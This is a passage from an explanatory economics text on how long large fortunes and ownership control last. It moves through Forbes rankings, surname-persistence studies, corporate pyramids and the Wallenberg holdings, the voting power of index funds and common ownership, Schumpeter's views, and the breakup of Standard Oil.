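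### The newest lists

The 2026 Forbes 400 are worth a combined $8 trillion, $1.4 trillion more than a year earlier. Twenty people hold half of the $8 trillion, according to the Russian news agency Prime (2026). They average $200 billion each, while the other 380 average about $10.5 billion. New industries still create places at the top. The youngest members include founders linked to the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Surge AI and Cognition, as Acosta Argote (2026) reports in *Así está el listado de los multimillonarios estadounidenses más jóvenes*.

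Turnover may have slowed, however. Zheng found that about 10 percent of members, or 40 people, dropped off the list each year, but the 2025 list had only 14 newcomers, according to GOBankingRates' *14 Billionaires Who Are New to the Forbes 400 List in 2025*. The figures are not quite comparable, because returning members also fill vacancies, and one year is weak evidence. But a slowdown would fit the decline in displacement that Gomez measured and the more rigid rankings that Fernholz and Hagler found.

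In June 2026, *Forbes* counted 54 American families with at least $10 billion, up from 45 in 2024 (Noude 2026, *Walton, Koch, Mars*). Ten are new to the ranking, so only one of the 45 seems to have dropped out. Together the 54 are worth $1.9 trillion, nearly $600 billion more than the total two years earlier, and the Waltons alone gained $253 billion. All but five of the families have reached a fourth generation. But the ranking leaves out every family that lost its money, so we can't use it to estimate how often fortunes last to a fourth generation.

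It also does not show that these fortunes have outlasted the firms that made them. The Waltons are worth $520 billion because Walmart is now worth more than $1 trillion. The Koch family has $157 billion and the Mars family $129 billion. Forbes separately values the private firms Koch Inc. at $185 billion and Mars at $121 billion, according to Punjab Kesari's *Forbes Ranks Top 25 US Private Family Businesses by Value* (2026). Korom and colleagues found that families still at least partly controlled most of the corporations behind the long-lasting fortunes they examined.

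Some families have stayed rich after selling the firm that made their fortune. Ross Perot made his from Electronic Data Systems, a computer services company he sold to General Motors in 1984. The company no longer exists as a separate business, but his descendants joined the family ranking in 2026. Such cases are probably more common than the lists suggest, because a family's wealth is harder to value once it has sold its firm and spread the proceeds. The evidence for lasting fortunes is clearest for families that still own the original business, but we learn the least from them about whether a fortune can outlast the firm.

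### Florence from 1427 to 2011

Magazine lists of the rich span just over forty years, which covers at most two generations. Economists use surnames to look further back. If the descendants of rich families still earn more than the descendants of poor ones, people whose surnames belonged to rich families centuries ago should, on average, have higher incomes today.

In a study first published in 2016, the economists Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti compared incomes in Florence in 1427 with the incomes of people who had the same surnames in 2011. The city surveyed the property of about 10,000 households for tax purposes in 1427, and many of their surnames survive there. Barone and Mocetti estimated the 1427 earnings for each surname, largely from people's occupations, and took the 2011 incomes from tax records. They called the connections "pseudo-links" because they could not trace individual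 family trees.

They estimated an elasticity of earnings of about 0.04. An elasticity tells us how far a difference among ancestors still shows among their descendants. If one surname earned k times as much as another in 1427, the formula predicts that people with that surname now earn k^0.04 times as much:

- twice as much in 1427: 2^0.04 = 1.03, or 3 percent more today
- ten times as much in 1427: 10^0.04 = 1.10, or 10 percent more today

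Barone and Mocetti compared present-day Florentines whose surname ranked near the top for earnings in 1427 (the 90th percentile) with those whose surname ranked near the bottom (the 10th). The first group earned about 5 percent more and had more than 10 percent more real wealth, chiefly property. Descendants of the old elite were also more likely to work in certain high-status professions.

These differences are small, but it is surprising that they exist at all. Nearly six centuries is about twenty generations. In modern rich countries, studies that compare parents with their children usually estimate an elasticity of earnings between 0.2 and 0.5. If families had passed on half of their advantage in each generation, only about a millionth would remain after twenty. To leave 0.04, each generation must have passed on about 85 percent:

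0.85^20 ≈ 0.04

Barone and Mocetti suggest that families hardly changed places before industrialization, and that some of them kept privileged access to certain professions.

### Rare surnames in England

Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins found something similar in England. They recorded how much nearly 19,000 people with rare surnames left at death between 1858 and 2012. Rare surnames are more likely than common ones to identify a real family. Korom and colleagues cite their main result, a substantial correlation between the wealth of families five generations apart. Clark and Cummins estimate that the elasticity of wealth from one generation to the next was between 0.70 and 0.75.

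That is higher than most estimates based on comparing parents with their children. Clark and Cummins explain the difference by supposing that a person's wealth reflects both their family's lasting position and a good deal of luck. A son may die poor after one bad investment and still pass on his education and connections to his children. Comparing one father with one son therefore makes the family's position look less stable than it is. Averaging over everyone with the surname cancels out much of the luck.

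Suppose that families pass on 73 percent of their position each generation, but that luck reduces the measured link between father and son to 0.45. After five generations, the measured link would be about 0.13, because luck weakens it only once rather than again in each generation. Someone who saw only fathers and sons might expect 0.45^5, or about 0.02.

Even so, large fortunes shrink quickly toward the average. If a family starts with ten times the average wealth and the elasticity is between 0.70 and 0.75, its descendants after five generations should have about 1.5 to 1.7 times the average.

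The sociologist Florencia Torche and the economist Alejandro Corvalan argued in 2018 that the surname method, which compares averages by surname, can measure the persistence of groups rather than families. People who share a surname often share a region, a religion or an ethnic background. If one region stays richer than another for a century, surnames common there will stay rich, even if the ranking of families within the region keeps changing.

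In Florence, two people with the same surname may be unrelated, and such false matches probably make the measured persistence too low. Selection could make it too high. Surnames vanish when families die out or move away, and if poor families kept their names in the city only when they did well, the surviving families would not be representative. Barone and Mocetti checked for both problems and still found persistence.

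A surname also follows only one line of descent. Nineteen generations back, it leads to one of 2^19, or 524,288, places in the family tree, although the same people must fill many of those places. A surname can predict income today only if rich families kept marrying into other rich families, or if something besides money was passed down with the name.

These studies cannot show whether any particular fortune survived. A Florentine with a well-placed surname might have inherited a workshop, a legal career or a habit of sending children to university, none of which gives a family power over the city. If the formula for earnings held at the extremes, people whose ancestors earned a thousand times as much as their neighbors in 1427 would now earn about a third more than those neighbors' descendants. That is a real advantage, but it isn't enough to buy control of a large company.

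## When does lasting ownership bring control over firms?

The founder of Tarn Pumps could choose its board with 30 percent of the shares because many other shares go unvoted. About 71 percent of retail shareholders do not vote, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Say on Pay 2025 Proxy Voting Review of Large Asset Managers* (2026). If Tarn's small investors, who hold 63 percent of the company, fail to vote at that rate and everyone else votes, the founder casts 30 of every 55 votes and wins any ballot by herself.

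A diversified owner usually gives this up. An owner with wealth W who wants a stake s in each of several companies worth V apiece can afford

n = W / (s × V)

of them. A billion dollars buys 30 percent stakes in sixteen companies the size of Tarn. At the death rates used earlier for the portfolio of a thousand firms, one of the sixteen would fail and wipe out its shareholders about every nine years, costing the owner 6 percent of the fortune each time. A rich owner can therefore be fairly safe and still control small firms.

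Control of a big firm is harder to buy. Thirty percent of Walmart would cost more than $300 billion, which is more than the combined wealth of the Koch and Mars families. An owner that spreads $1 billion over a thousand firms of Tarn's size also lacks control, because it has only half a percent of the votes in each.

An investor with a small share of a firm's capital can still gain influence over it in two ways. One is to arrange the shareholdings so that a little capital carries a lot of votes. The other is to manage so much money that even a small stake in every company is among that company's largest.

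### Chains of companies

In a pyramid, an owner controls one company, which controls a second, which controls a third. Suppose a family holds 51 percent of company A, A holds 51 percent of B, and B holds 51 percent of C. The family picks A's board, A's board votes the shares in B, and B's board votes the shares in C. The family therefore controls C completely, but its claim on C's profits is only

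0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.133

or about 13 percent. If C is worth $1 billion, and A and B have no debts and own nothing else, B's stake is worth $510 million, A is worth $260 million and the family's shares are worth $133 million. Outside shareholders supplied the other $867 million. With $1.3 billion, the family could build ten such chains and control $10 billion of companies in ten different industries.

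An owner's claim on profit is the product of the stakes at each level of the chain, so it soon becomes small. The owner keeps control, however, as long as they can win the vote at each level. A fourth tier would cut the family's claim to 6.8 percent. If 30 percent of the shares is enough to win the vote at each of three tiers, the family can keep control with a claim of only 2.7 percent.

That gap gives the family a reason to take money out of C. If the family also owns a supplier outright and has C overpay it by $1 million, the family gains $1 million at the supplier and loses $133,000 through the chain. A family that owned all of C would gain nothing from the overpayment. Outside investors can foresee this and will pay less for the shares unless the law protects them.

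Pyramids also limit the family's losses when a firm fails. If C goes bankrupt, limited liability protects the companies above it, so the family loses at most $133 million even though it controlled a company worth $1 billion.

The other device is to issue shares with unequal votes. The Canadian gold miner Barrick combined both devices in the mid-1990s. Its founder, Peter Munk, had 79.7 percent of the votes in a holding company called Horsham but only 7.3 percent of its capital, and Horsham owned 16.3 percent of Barrick. Munk was chairman and chief executive of both companies, and his stake in Horsham gave him a claim on about 1.2 percent of Barrick's profits.

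### Who controls large firms?

The Barrick example comes from *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1998), which looked for the ultimate owners of the twenty largest listed firms in each of 27 rich economies. When another company held a large block of shares, the paper traced that company's shareholders, and so on until it reached a family, a government or an institution that nobody controlled. It counted a firm as controlled if someone held more than 20 percent of the votes at every link in the chain. It repeated the exercise with a 10 percent threshold, and with medium-sized firms worth a little over $500 million.

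| Firms, and votes needed for control | No controlling owner | Controlled by a family |
|---|---|---|
| Largest firms, 20 percent | 36% | 30% |
| Largest firms, 10 percent | 24% | 35% |
| Medium firms, 20 percent | 24% | 45% |
| Medium firms, 10 percent | 11% | 53% |

On the 20 percent test, governments controlled another 18 percent of the largest firms, and banks and insurers only about 5 percent.

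Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means had argued in 1932 that American companies had so many small shareholders that the managers were in charge. On the 20 percent test, this was still true of all twenty of the largest British firms and sixteen of the twenty largest American ones. In Argentina, Greece and Belgium, hardly any fitted the description. (American pyramids had been common too, until taxes and regulation turned against them in the 1930s.)

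Of the largest firms that had a controlling owner, 26 percent were controlled through a pyramid with at least one other listed company in the chain. Shares with unequal voting rights mattered less, since an owner needed on average 18.6 percent of a firm's capital to get 20 percent of its votes. In at least 69 percent of family-controlled firms, a family member was chief executive, chairman or vice-chairman. 71 percent of family-controlled firms had no second large shareholder who might have kept the family in check.

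La Porta and colleagues found that 48 percent of firms had no controlling owner in countries where the law protected small shareholders well, compared with 27 percent in other countries. They suggest that founders in the other countries keep control because they would be at the mercy of whoever took over from them. The data are thirty years old and probably understate how much families control because they leave out private firms. The 20 percent test also misses some cases, including Barrick. In *Corporate Control around the World*, Aminadav and Papaioannou (2016) traced the owners of more than 40,000 listed firms in 127 countries between 2004 and 2012 and also found large differences between countries.

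### The Wallenbergs

When La Porta and colleagues studied Swedish companies, the Wallenberg family controlled five of the ten most valuable, including ABB, an engineering group. The family held shares in Investor, a listed holding company. Investor led a group with 43.1 percent of the votes in Incentive, another listed company, which had 32.8 percent of the votes in ABB.

The chain to ABB is shorter now because Investor holds ABB's shares directly. The charity at the top of the chain is a foundation that the banker Knut Wallenberg and his wife Alice, who had no children, set up in 1917 with shares worth 20 million kronor. At the end of 2025 the foundation held 20.1 percent of Investor's capital and 43.0 percent of its votes, according to Investor AB's *Annual report 2025*.

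Investor has 1,247 million A shares with one vote each and 1,822 million B shares with a tenth of a vote each. The A shares make up 41 percent of the capital and carry 87 percent of the votes, so a buyer could get a majority of the votes with 23 percent of the capital if enough A shares were for sale. The foundation has 43.0 percent of the votes, almost exactly what it would have if all its shares were A shares. Together with the family's smaller foundations, it controls 50 percent of the votes, according to Patricia Industries' *The Wallenberg family has been developing companies for over 150 years*.

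Several of the companies in which Investor owns stakes also have shares with unequal voting rights. The last column of the table multiplies Investor's share of each company's capital by the main foundation's 20.1 percent stake in Investor.

| Company | Investor's capital | Investor's votes | Foundation's claim through Investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saab | 30.2% | 39.7% | 6.1% |
| SEB | 21.8% | 21.9% | 4.4% |
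| Electrolux | 17.9% | 30.4% | 3.6% |
| Atlas Copco | 17.1% | 22.3% | 3.4% |
| ABB | 14.4% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| Ericsson | 9.9% | 24.8% | 2.0% |

A claim on 2 percent of Ericsson's profits thus comes with a quarter of its votes and a Wallenberg as vice-chairman. Another Wallenberg chairs Saab and SEB. Investor calls itself a substantial minority owner that influences "key strategic decisions through board representation", which is weaker than the outright control in the three-company example. The other shareholders could outvote Investor at any company in the table if they united, but they seldom have a reason to. Investor's net assets of 1,087 billion kronor are also spread over enough companies that it could survive losing one.

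Members of the family have largely led the foundation and many of the companies "without any ownership stake", according to the Financial Times' *The Wallenbergs* (2017). The foundation's money goes to Swedish research. No heir can spend the endowment or demand a share of it, so it avoids the division among descendants that shrinks most old fortunes. The family instead passes down seats on boards. The fifth generation is in charge and the sixth is getting involved, according to the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation.

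The foundation now has assets of 303 billion kronor. The original gift would be worth 744 million in today's money, so the foundation's assets have grown by about 5.7 percent a year after inflation, assuming nobody made large gifts to it later. It also gave away nearly 42 billion over that time. In 2025 it granted 2.5 billion, about 0.8 percent of its assets. By the arithmetic given earlier, an owner that spends so little and has no heirs can expect its share of total wealth to rise.

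The Wallenbergs are a famous case because they lasted. Ivar Kreuger, who built a match and finance empire in Sweden in the 1920s, also used shares with tiny voting rights, but he borrowed heavily, and his empire collapsed in 1932. By contrast, the Wallenbergs' holding company, Investor, has net debt of about 2 percent of its assets.

### Control through size

Three American asset managers are also among Investor's ten largest shareholders. Vanguard has 3.2 percent of the capital and 2.1 percent of the votes, BlackRock has 2.6 and 0.6 percent, and Fidelity has 1.7 and 0.4 percent. None of them has much influence over Investor. Similar stakes bring more influence in American companies, where most shares have one vote and few families own large blocks.

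BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street are the three largest index fund managers. BlackRock's clients held $8.9 trillion of shares in listed companies in June 2026, more than 90 percent of it in index strategies, according to BlackRock's *2026 Global Voting Spotlight* (2026). Vanguard manages about $12 trillion, including bonds, according to InvestmentNews' *Vanguard names Former Lazard CEO Kenneth Jacobs as board chairman* (2026).

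The Harvard forum's review of pay votes puts the Big Three's combined holdings at 15 to 16 percent of the S&P 500 and reports that they are the top shareholders in more than three quarters of those companies. *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* (Goswami 2025) gives roughly 20 percent of the US stock market. Their share of the votes cast is higher, because about 71 percent of retail shareholders and 9 percent of institutional ones do not vote. If retail investors hold 30 percent of a company and institutions hold 70 percent, shareholders cast about 72 votes for every 100 shares. A block of 16 percent then has 22 percent of the votes cast, and a block of 20 percent has 28 percent.

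A single owner with that stake would have control under the test that La Porta and colleagues used. But the stake is split among three rival firms, and none of them usually holds more than a tenth of a large company.

### Do the three use their power?

The political scientists Jan Fichtner, Eelke Heemskerk and Javier Garcia-Bernardo argued in 2017 that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street do influence the companies whose shares they hold, mostly out of public view. Counted as one shareholder, the three were the largest in 88 percent of S&P 500 companies. Each also voted nearly all its funds' shares the same way, so those shares acted as a single block. Fichtner and colleagues found that the three sided with management in more than 90 percent of votes, but considered this a poor measure of influence. A fund manager can press a company in private meetings, and executives who know what their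 largest shareholders want may act without being asked.

In *The Problem of Twelve* (2023), the law professor John Coates argues that as index funds keep growing, about a dozen people at a few institutions could have practical power over most large American companies, with little public scrutiny. The political economist Benjamin Braun focuses more on these managers' incentives, under what he calls "asset manager capitalism". Earlier shareholders either had a lot of money in one company or held stakes too small to give them influence. The large asset managers have large stakes across the market but little direct interest in how any single company does, because they live on fees from other people's money.

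The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst conclude that index fund managers will do too little and defer to executives too much, partly because of the fees they earn. Corbel Industries is worth $2.34 billion, and the index fund owns 5 percent of it. If the fund's manager works hard on Corbel's problems and raises the company's value by 10 percent, the savers in the fund gain $11.7 million. A manager that charges 0.1 percent a year earns an extra $11,700 a year, which would not pay for an analyst. Rival funds that hold the same index get the same gain without doing any of the work. The manager may also want to sell retirement plans to the companies whose executives it is supposed to watch.

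The voting records look more like what Bebchuk and Hirst expect.

- Vanguard backed 8.6 percent of the candidates whom dissident shareholders put up for board seats at large and medium-sized US companies in 2025. State Street backed 11 percent and BlackRock 14 percent, according to Goswami.
- The three supported 7.5 percent of shareholders' own resolutions on average in 2025, down from about 9 percent, according to Morningstar.
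- The ten largest US managers, a group that includes the three, sided with management more often than the next forty, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (2026) reports.

BlackRock voted on 154,110 proposals at more than 12,000 companies in the year to June 2026, and followed management's advice on about 88 percent of them. Just over 60 people handle this work, or about one for every 2,500 proposals, though some managers have begun to use AI to help. Most of the proposals are routine, but a team that size cannot second-guess each company's strategy.

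They can, though, apply one rule to all of them at almost no cost. BlackRock refused to support directors at 1,819 companies that year because it thought the board was not independent enough. A board that wants BlackRock's votes can read the policy in advance and comply. The incentive problem that Bebchuk and Hirst describe is therefore most serious for decisions specific to one company, such as whether to build a factory. It is much weaker for general rules about how boards should work, where the three probably have a good deal of power.

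Outsiders can push them to change their voting policies. After years of attacks by Republican officials on environmental and social investing, all three dropped board diversity from their policies for 2026 and now ask for less on sustainability, according to Weil's *Updated for 2026 Proxy Season*. An owner with secure control of its votes would have had less reason to make these changes.

### The network of owners

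In 2011 Stefania Vitali, James Glattfelder and Stefano Battiston of ETH Zurich tried to measure control of companies across the world economy. They took 43,060 transnational companies from a 2007 database, traced everyone who owned shares in them directly or through other companies, and calculated how much of the companies' combined value each shareholder could control. They tried several rules for turning shares into control, and the results were broadly similar.

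737 shareholders controlled 80 percent of the value. The network had a small core of companies that owned large parts of one another, and 147 of these companies controlled nearly 40 percent of the value. Newspapers reported that these 147 companies ran the world. About three quarters of the companies in the core were financial firms.

A more mundane explanation may be that the top shareholders were mostly managing other people's money. Barclays, Capital Group, Fidelity's parent company, AXA and State Street led the list, and all of them managed large amounts for clients. The method counted a share held for a pension saver in the same way as a share held by a founder. Walton Enterprises, through which the Walton family holds Walmart shares, came fifteenth, far behind Barclays. Yet the Waltons could choose Walmart's board, while there is no obvious example of a company whose board Barclays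 chose through its index funds.

Vitali and colleagues recognized that many of these institutions might not seek control, and pointed to evidence that large shareholders have influence even when they do not run a company. Their point is reasonable, but it makes 40 percent an upper limit on what the core could decide if it acted together, which they did not show it had ever done.

The list also gives some evidence of how long such positions last. Lehman Brothers, in 34th place, went bankrupt in 2008. Barclays sold its index fund business to BlackRock in 2009, along with the power to vote the funds' shares. The clients whose money had put Barclays first on the list mostly kept their shares and got a new manager. Glattfelder and Battiston later studied the network from 2007 to 2012, across the financial crisis, and found that influence stayed concentrated in a small part of it, while some of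 the companies there changed.

### When rivals have the same owners

If one fund owns part of every airline, it loses money in a price war between them, because the airlines take customers from one another while passengers pay lower fares. The fund would therefore prefer the airlines not to compete too hard. Economists call this kind of shareholding common ownership, and they disagree about whether it affects prices.

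The standard theory supposes that a firm's managers care about their shareholders' whole portfolios. They then maximize their own profit plus some fraction κ of each rival's profit. If a shareholder's influence is proportional to its stake, the weight that firm f puts on rival g is

κ = Σ(stake in f × stake in g) / Σ(stake in f)²

where each sum runs over all shareholders. Return to the time when Tarn and Corbel were rivals, with one fund owning 5 percent of each. Tarn's founder owned 30 percent of Tarn and none of Corbel, and the small investors' holdings are too small to matter here. Tarn's weight on Corbel's profit is

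(0.05 × 0.05) / (0.30² + 0.05²) = 0.027

so Tarn's managers would give up a dollar of profit only if Corbel gained $37. Corbel has no founder. If the fund is its only large shareholder, the same formula gives

(0.05 × 0.05) / 0.05² = 1

and Corbel's managers would care as much about Tarn's profit as about their own, all because of a shareholder with 5 percent. Anyone who doubts that a 5 percent holder has that much sway should also doubt large values of κ.

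Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson calculated how much weight each S&P 500 company would put on another's profits, relative to its own, if it acted in its shareholders' interests. The average weight rose from about 0.2 in 1980 to nearly 0.7 in 2017. They attributed most of the rise to investors in general becoming more diversified, and less to BlackRock and Vanguard in particular. The weights measure incentives, which managers may ignore.

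In a 2018 study of US airlines, José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu compared fares on the same routes as the airlines' shareholders changed between 2001 and 2014. They estimated that fares on the average route were 3 to 7 percent higher than they would have been if the airlines had had separate owners. They also used BlackRock's purchase of the Barclays business as a test, because it suddenly increased common ownership by different amounts on different routes, for reasons unrelated to air travel. Fares rose more on routes where common ownership had risen more.

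Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone reanalyzed the data in 2022 and reached the opposite conclusion. The first study's measure combines who owns the airlines with each airline's share of passengers on a route. They found that the correlation with fares came from the passenger shares, not from ownership. Passenger shares can move with fares for many reasons. Several airlines were also bankrupt during the period, and the first study's result depended on how much control their shareholders were assumed to still have, which may have been none, as Tarn's bankruptcy showed.

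Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson ran a different kind of test on breakfast cereal. They estimated how shoppers respond to prices, then worked out what each cereal company would charge if it followed its common owners' interests and what it would charge if it maximized only its own profit. The assumption that each company maximized only its own profit fitted the data better.

It is also unclear how common ownership would raise prices. Nobody has produced written evidence of a fund telling an airline to keep its fares up. Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer, Mireia Giné and Schmalz proposed in 2023 that funds don't need to give such instructions. They found that executives' pay depends less on performance in firms with more common ownership, which may give executives less reason to compete for customers. That would fit the view that index managers are passive, and it would mean that an owner could weaken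 competition by doing very little. The evidence that common ownership raises prices is still too weak to support firm conclusions.

### The coal case

Texas and other Republican-led states took the theory to court in November 2024, when they sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard. They alleged that the three had bought large stakes in rival coal companies, joined climate groups and together used their shares to hold down coal output, which raised electricity bills. Ederer told S&P Global (2025) that it was the first case of its kind based on common ownership. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department supported the states' argument, according to ESG Dive.

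The managers answered that there was no evidence they had coordinated or told any coal producer to cut output, and that output rose in the years in question (Insurance Journal, 2026). In August 2025 the judge let most of the claims go ahead (Bloomberg Law, *BlackRock, State Street, Vanguard Must Face Antitrust Suit*, 2025). At that stage a judge considers only whether the states would have a case if their allegations were true.

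Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million and admitted nothing. It agreed in the Missouri Attorney General's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) that for five years it would not try to direct any US company's strategy, nominate directors, submit shareholder proposals, or threaten to sell shares to get its way. It must leave the PRI, a UN-backed network for responsible investment, and stay out of any group that calls for specific emissions targets or requires climate commitments from its members. Before each meeting with a company, it must tell the executives that its funds have "no intent to influence company strategy or operations".

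Most of this changes little for Vanguard. An index fund cannot threaten to sell its shares in a company that is in its index, and Vanguard rarely backed dissidents anyway. It may still vote on directors and on how boards are run, where its influence was probably greatest. But when a large shareholder declines to use its votes, the company's executives, or a founder with a 30 percent block, gain power.

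BlackRock and State Street continued to contest the case. In March 2026 they asked the judge to dismiss claims based on electricity buyers as too far removed from coal, and the states opposed the request in April, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*.

### The manager or its clients?

It is still unclear whose power this is, because the nurse with a retirement account bears the gains and losses while the asset manager has the votes. Her only hold over the manager is that she can move her money elsewhere. If enough savers did so, the manager would lose its votes. The Wallenberg foundation cannot lose its votes this way, and an asset manager is very unlikely to.

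Index fund managers have started to return some votes to their investors. BlackRock lets the clients behind $3.96 trillion of its $8.79 trillion in index shares choose how to vote, usually by picking one of several ready-made policies. Clients with $923 billion had done so by June 2026, which is 23 percent of the eligible assets and about a tenth of all the index shares. Vanguard's settlement requires it to try to offer a choice to investors with at least half of the assets in its own US share funds by June 2027, and to keep offering one until 2032. One option must be to vote as each company's management recommends.

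So far, most clients who can choose how their shares are voted have left the decision to BlackRock. Like the small investors in Tarn, they have little reason to choose, because their votes would hardly ever change a result. Voting choice would disperse the managers' power only if many more clients used it and did not all pick the same two or three policies. If they did all pick the same few, whoever writes those policies would hold a good part of the power.

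In January 2026 Vanguard also split its American fund management between two subsidiaries that it still owns and that have separate voting teams. It told ThinkAdvisor that the aim was to "further diversify perspectives" (*Vanguard Completes Split Into 2 Advisory Businesses*, 2026). Figures in Vanguard's *Illustrative beneficial ownership information* show that the subsidiaries' holdings are unequal. If the split had taken place at the end of 2025, one would have held about 85 percent of Vanguard's 845 million Amazon shares. The larger holder of its American Airlines shares would have had 54 percent.

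## Did firm failure ever limit economic power?

The Wallenbergs and the largest index fund managers have kept their positions while many of the companies around them disappeared. But looking only at survivors makes ownership seem safer than it was. The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that failing firms usually brought down the families that owned them. If he was right, firm failure limited the power of owners as well as firms.

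### Schumpeter's hotel

Schumpeter (1950), in *Creative Destruction*, a chapter of a book first published in 1942, argues that competition from new products, new technologies and new kinds of organization matters much more than price competition between firms that sell similar goods, which economists of his day mostly studied. Such innovations threaten the existence of old firms as well as their profits. Corner shops, for example, may coexist for years until a supermarket or mail-order house drives them all out of business.

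A company with no competitors may still keep its prices down because its managers fear that a rival will emerge. Schumpeter thought this happened in many cases, though not all. If so, a count of failed firms understates how much the threat of failure restrains surviving firms.

Schumpeter had already applied the argument to families in *The Theory of Economic Development*, which appeared in English in 1934. An entrepreneur gets rich by introducing something new, and the profit lasts only until competitors catch up. By then the family's wealth consists of a business. The heirs inherit the business but not necessarily the founder's ability, and they run it along traditional lines until a new entrepreneur destroys it. He quotes an American saying, "three generations from overalls to overalls", and compares the upper classes to hotels that are always full of people, but never the same people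 for long.

In a 1927 essay on social classes, Schumpeter again used the image of a hotel and added that of a bus. Both can stay full while the people in them change. The essay treats the family, rather than the individual, as the unit that rises and falls. It argues that a family cannot keep its place just by taking good care of what it has, because others keep finding better uses for capital.

Schumpeter offered little evidence for any of this. He called exceptions rare, and admitted in a footnote that hardly anyone had investigated the subject. But we can check his claim roughly against the death rates of listed companies. By the earlier arithmetic, a family that keeps its whole fortune in one firm at a time has a 29 percent chance of losing it within fifty years. Over ninety years, or about three generations, the chance is

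1 − e^(−0.0069 × 90) = 0.46

If every removal by an exchange counts as a total loss, the figure is 93 percent. So the saying about overalls is plausible for a family that owns one small or weak firm, but too pessimistic for one that owns a large, healthy firm. It hardly applies to a family that spreads its money over a thousand firms. Schumpeter's argument depends on the heirs keeping the business, but it doesn't explain why they couldn't sell.

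The economist Ludwig von Mises made a similar claim in *Socialism*, writing that commercial and industrial wealth seldom stays in one family for long. He made an exception for wealth invested in land and mines. A diversified holding of shares is more like land in this respect, since no rival can make the whole stock market obsolete.

Another objection is that the people at the top may not change very often. In *The Schumpeter hotel* (2016), Branko Milanovic notes that Americans long accepted wide gaps between rich and poor because they believed that people often changed places. He cites work by Miles Corak and others showing that unequal countries tend to have less mobility between generations. That research covers the incomes of whole populations, so it is weak evidence about the few hundred largest fortunes, a group that new founders have kept joining. But it does show that we can't assume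 people are mobile just because firms are failing.

### People who do lose when a firm dies

Firm failure most plausibly limits the economic power of people who have everything in one company, as founders often do. Samuel Insull, who built a pyramid of American electricity companies, was worth around $150 million in 1929. He had pledged his shares as security for loans, and when share prices collapsed, the banks took control. He died in 1938 owing millions more than he had.

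When a firm fails, its managers lose their power almost by definition, since it comes with the job. In 1989 the economist Stuart Gilson studied listed American firms that were in default, bankrupt or renegotiating their debts. In any given year, 52 percent of them changed senior managers. The managers who left did not work for another exchange-listed firm for at least three years, whereas a diversified shareholder in the same firms could buy shares in another firm immediately.

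Firm failure also hurts teams. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs at struggling firms in the 1980s. Years later, these workers still earned about 25 percent less than they otherwise would have. Part of the loss probably came from leaving employers that paid unusually well. But part of it suggests that some of their knowledge was useful only at the old firm with their old colleagues, and that someone who bought the firm's machines could not recover it.

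### What happened to Standard Oil

Schumpeter used Standard Oil as an example of an aggressor, a firm that reorganizes a whole industry. John D. Rockefeller built it largely by buying out other refiners. The historian H. W. Brands says in *25 for 25 Standard Oil Company 1870* that Rockefeller offered them cash or Standard shares. Those who took cash got fair value, those who took shares got rich as Standard grew, and those who refused both generally went under. Hundreds of refineries stopped operating as separate businesses, but many of their owners became richer.

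Governments tried to end Standard Oil twice. In 1892 an Ohio court ordered Standard Oil of Ohio to leave the trust that held the group together. The podcast Acquired's *Standard Oil Part II* quotes the biographer Ron Chernow, who calls the reorganization that followed "a charade to appease the courts". The members of the executive committee gave up their titles and became presidents of twenty affiliated companies. The group later gathered its shares in a New Jersey holding company.

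On May 15, 1911, the US Supreme Court ordered the breakup of Standard Oil into what became 34 separate companies, according to ABA Journal's *May 15, 1911*. The holding company had to give up its shares in the other 33, and it distributed them to its own shareholders in proportion to their existing stakes. Rockefeller held about a quarter of the shares, or nearly 30 percent according to JPT's *John D. Rockefeller the Man Who Built America*, so he became the largest shareholder in companies that were now nominal rivals.

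Rockefeller became much richer after the breakup. RallyPoint's *John D. Rockefeller* reports that shares in the successor companies doubled and tripled in their early years. Chernow puts Rockefeller's fortune at roughly $300 million in 1911 and $900 million in 1913. The court's decision may not account for the gain. Standard had been secretive about its accounts, and investors could now see what its parts earned. Americans were also buying cars, so the companies that had sold kerosene for lamps could sell gasoline instead.

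The Library of Congress (2020) calls Rockefeller the world's first billionaire, although Chernow's figure of $900 million falls just short. Prices rose about 25-fold between 1913 and 2017, so that fortune was worth about $22 billion in 2017 dollars. RallyPoint misleadingly gives his peak wealth as $400 billion after adjusting for inflation, but that is what 2 percent of the American economy would have come to in 2017.

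The breakup did not quickly limit Standard Oil's power over its customers. The Federal Trade Commission reported in 1917 that the Standard companies still kept to separate territories and hardly competed, and it blamed their common shareholders. Economists now have the same worry about index funds that own shares in competing airlines, though Rockefeller's stakes were far larger. Ordinary competition had already done more to limit Standard's power, so Schumpeter's account fits the company much better than its owner. Standard refined about 90 percent of American oil around 1880 but about 64 percent by 1911, because producers such as Gulf and Texaco had grown up around new oil fields in Texas.

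### How the Rockefellers lost their share

In 1913, Rockefeller's wealth equaled about 2 percent of US annual output. His share of total American wealth was smaller, since the country's wealth is several times its annual output. In 1974, when his grandson Nelson was about to become vice president, the family's financial adviser told Congress that 84 relatives together held a little over $1 billion. Chang and colleagues put the family's wealth above $10 billion in 2024.

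| Year | Family wealth | Compared with yearly US output |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | $0.9 billion | about 2% |
| 1974 | $1.0 billion | 0.07% |
| 2024 | $10 billion | 0.035% |

Measured this way, the fortune's relative size halved about every 12 or 13 years until 1974, then took about fifty years to halve again. The 1974 figure may be too low, because share prices were near the bottom of a slump and the family had reasons to appear less wealthy. Even so, most of the decline clearly came in the first sixty years.

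None of the decline came from firm death. Several of the 34 companies did very well, and two eventually merged to form ExxonMobil. The family also had plenty of money outside oil. According to WellWiki's *Standard Oil*, Standard paid $548 million in dividends between 1882 and 1906, a quarter of which would be $137 million. In 1901 Rockefeller sold his iron mines to U.S. Steel, largely for shares.

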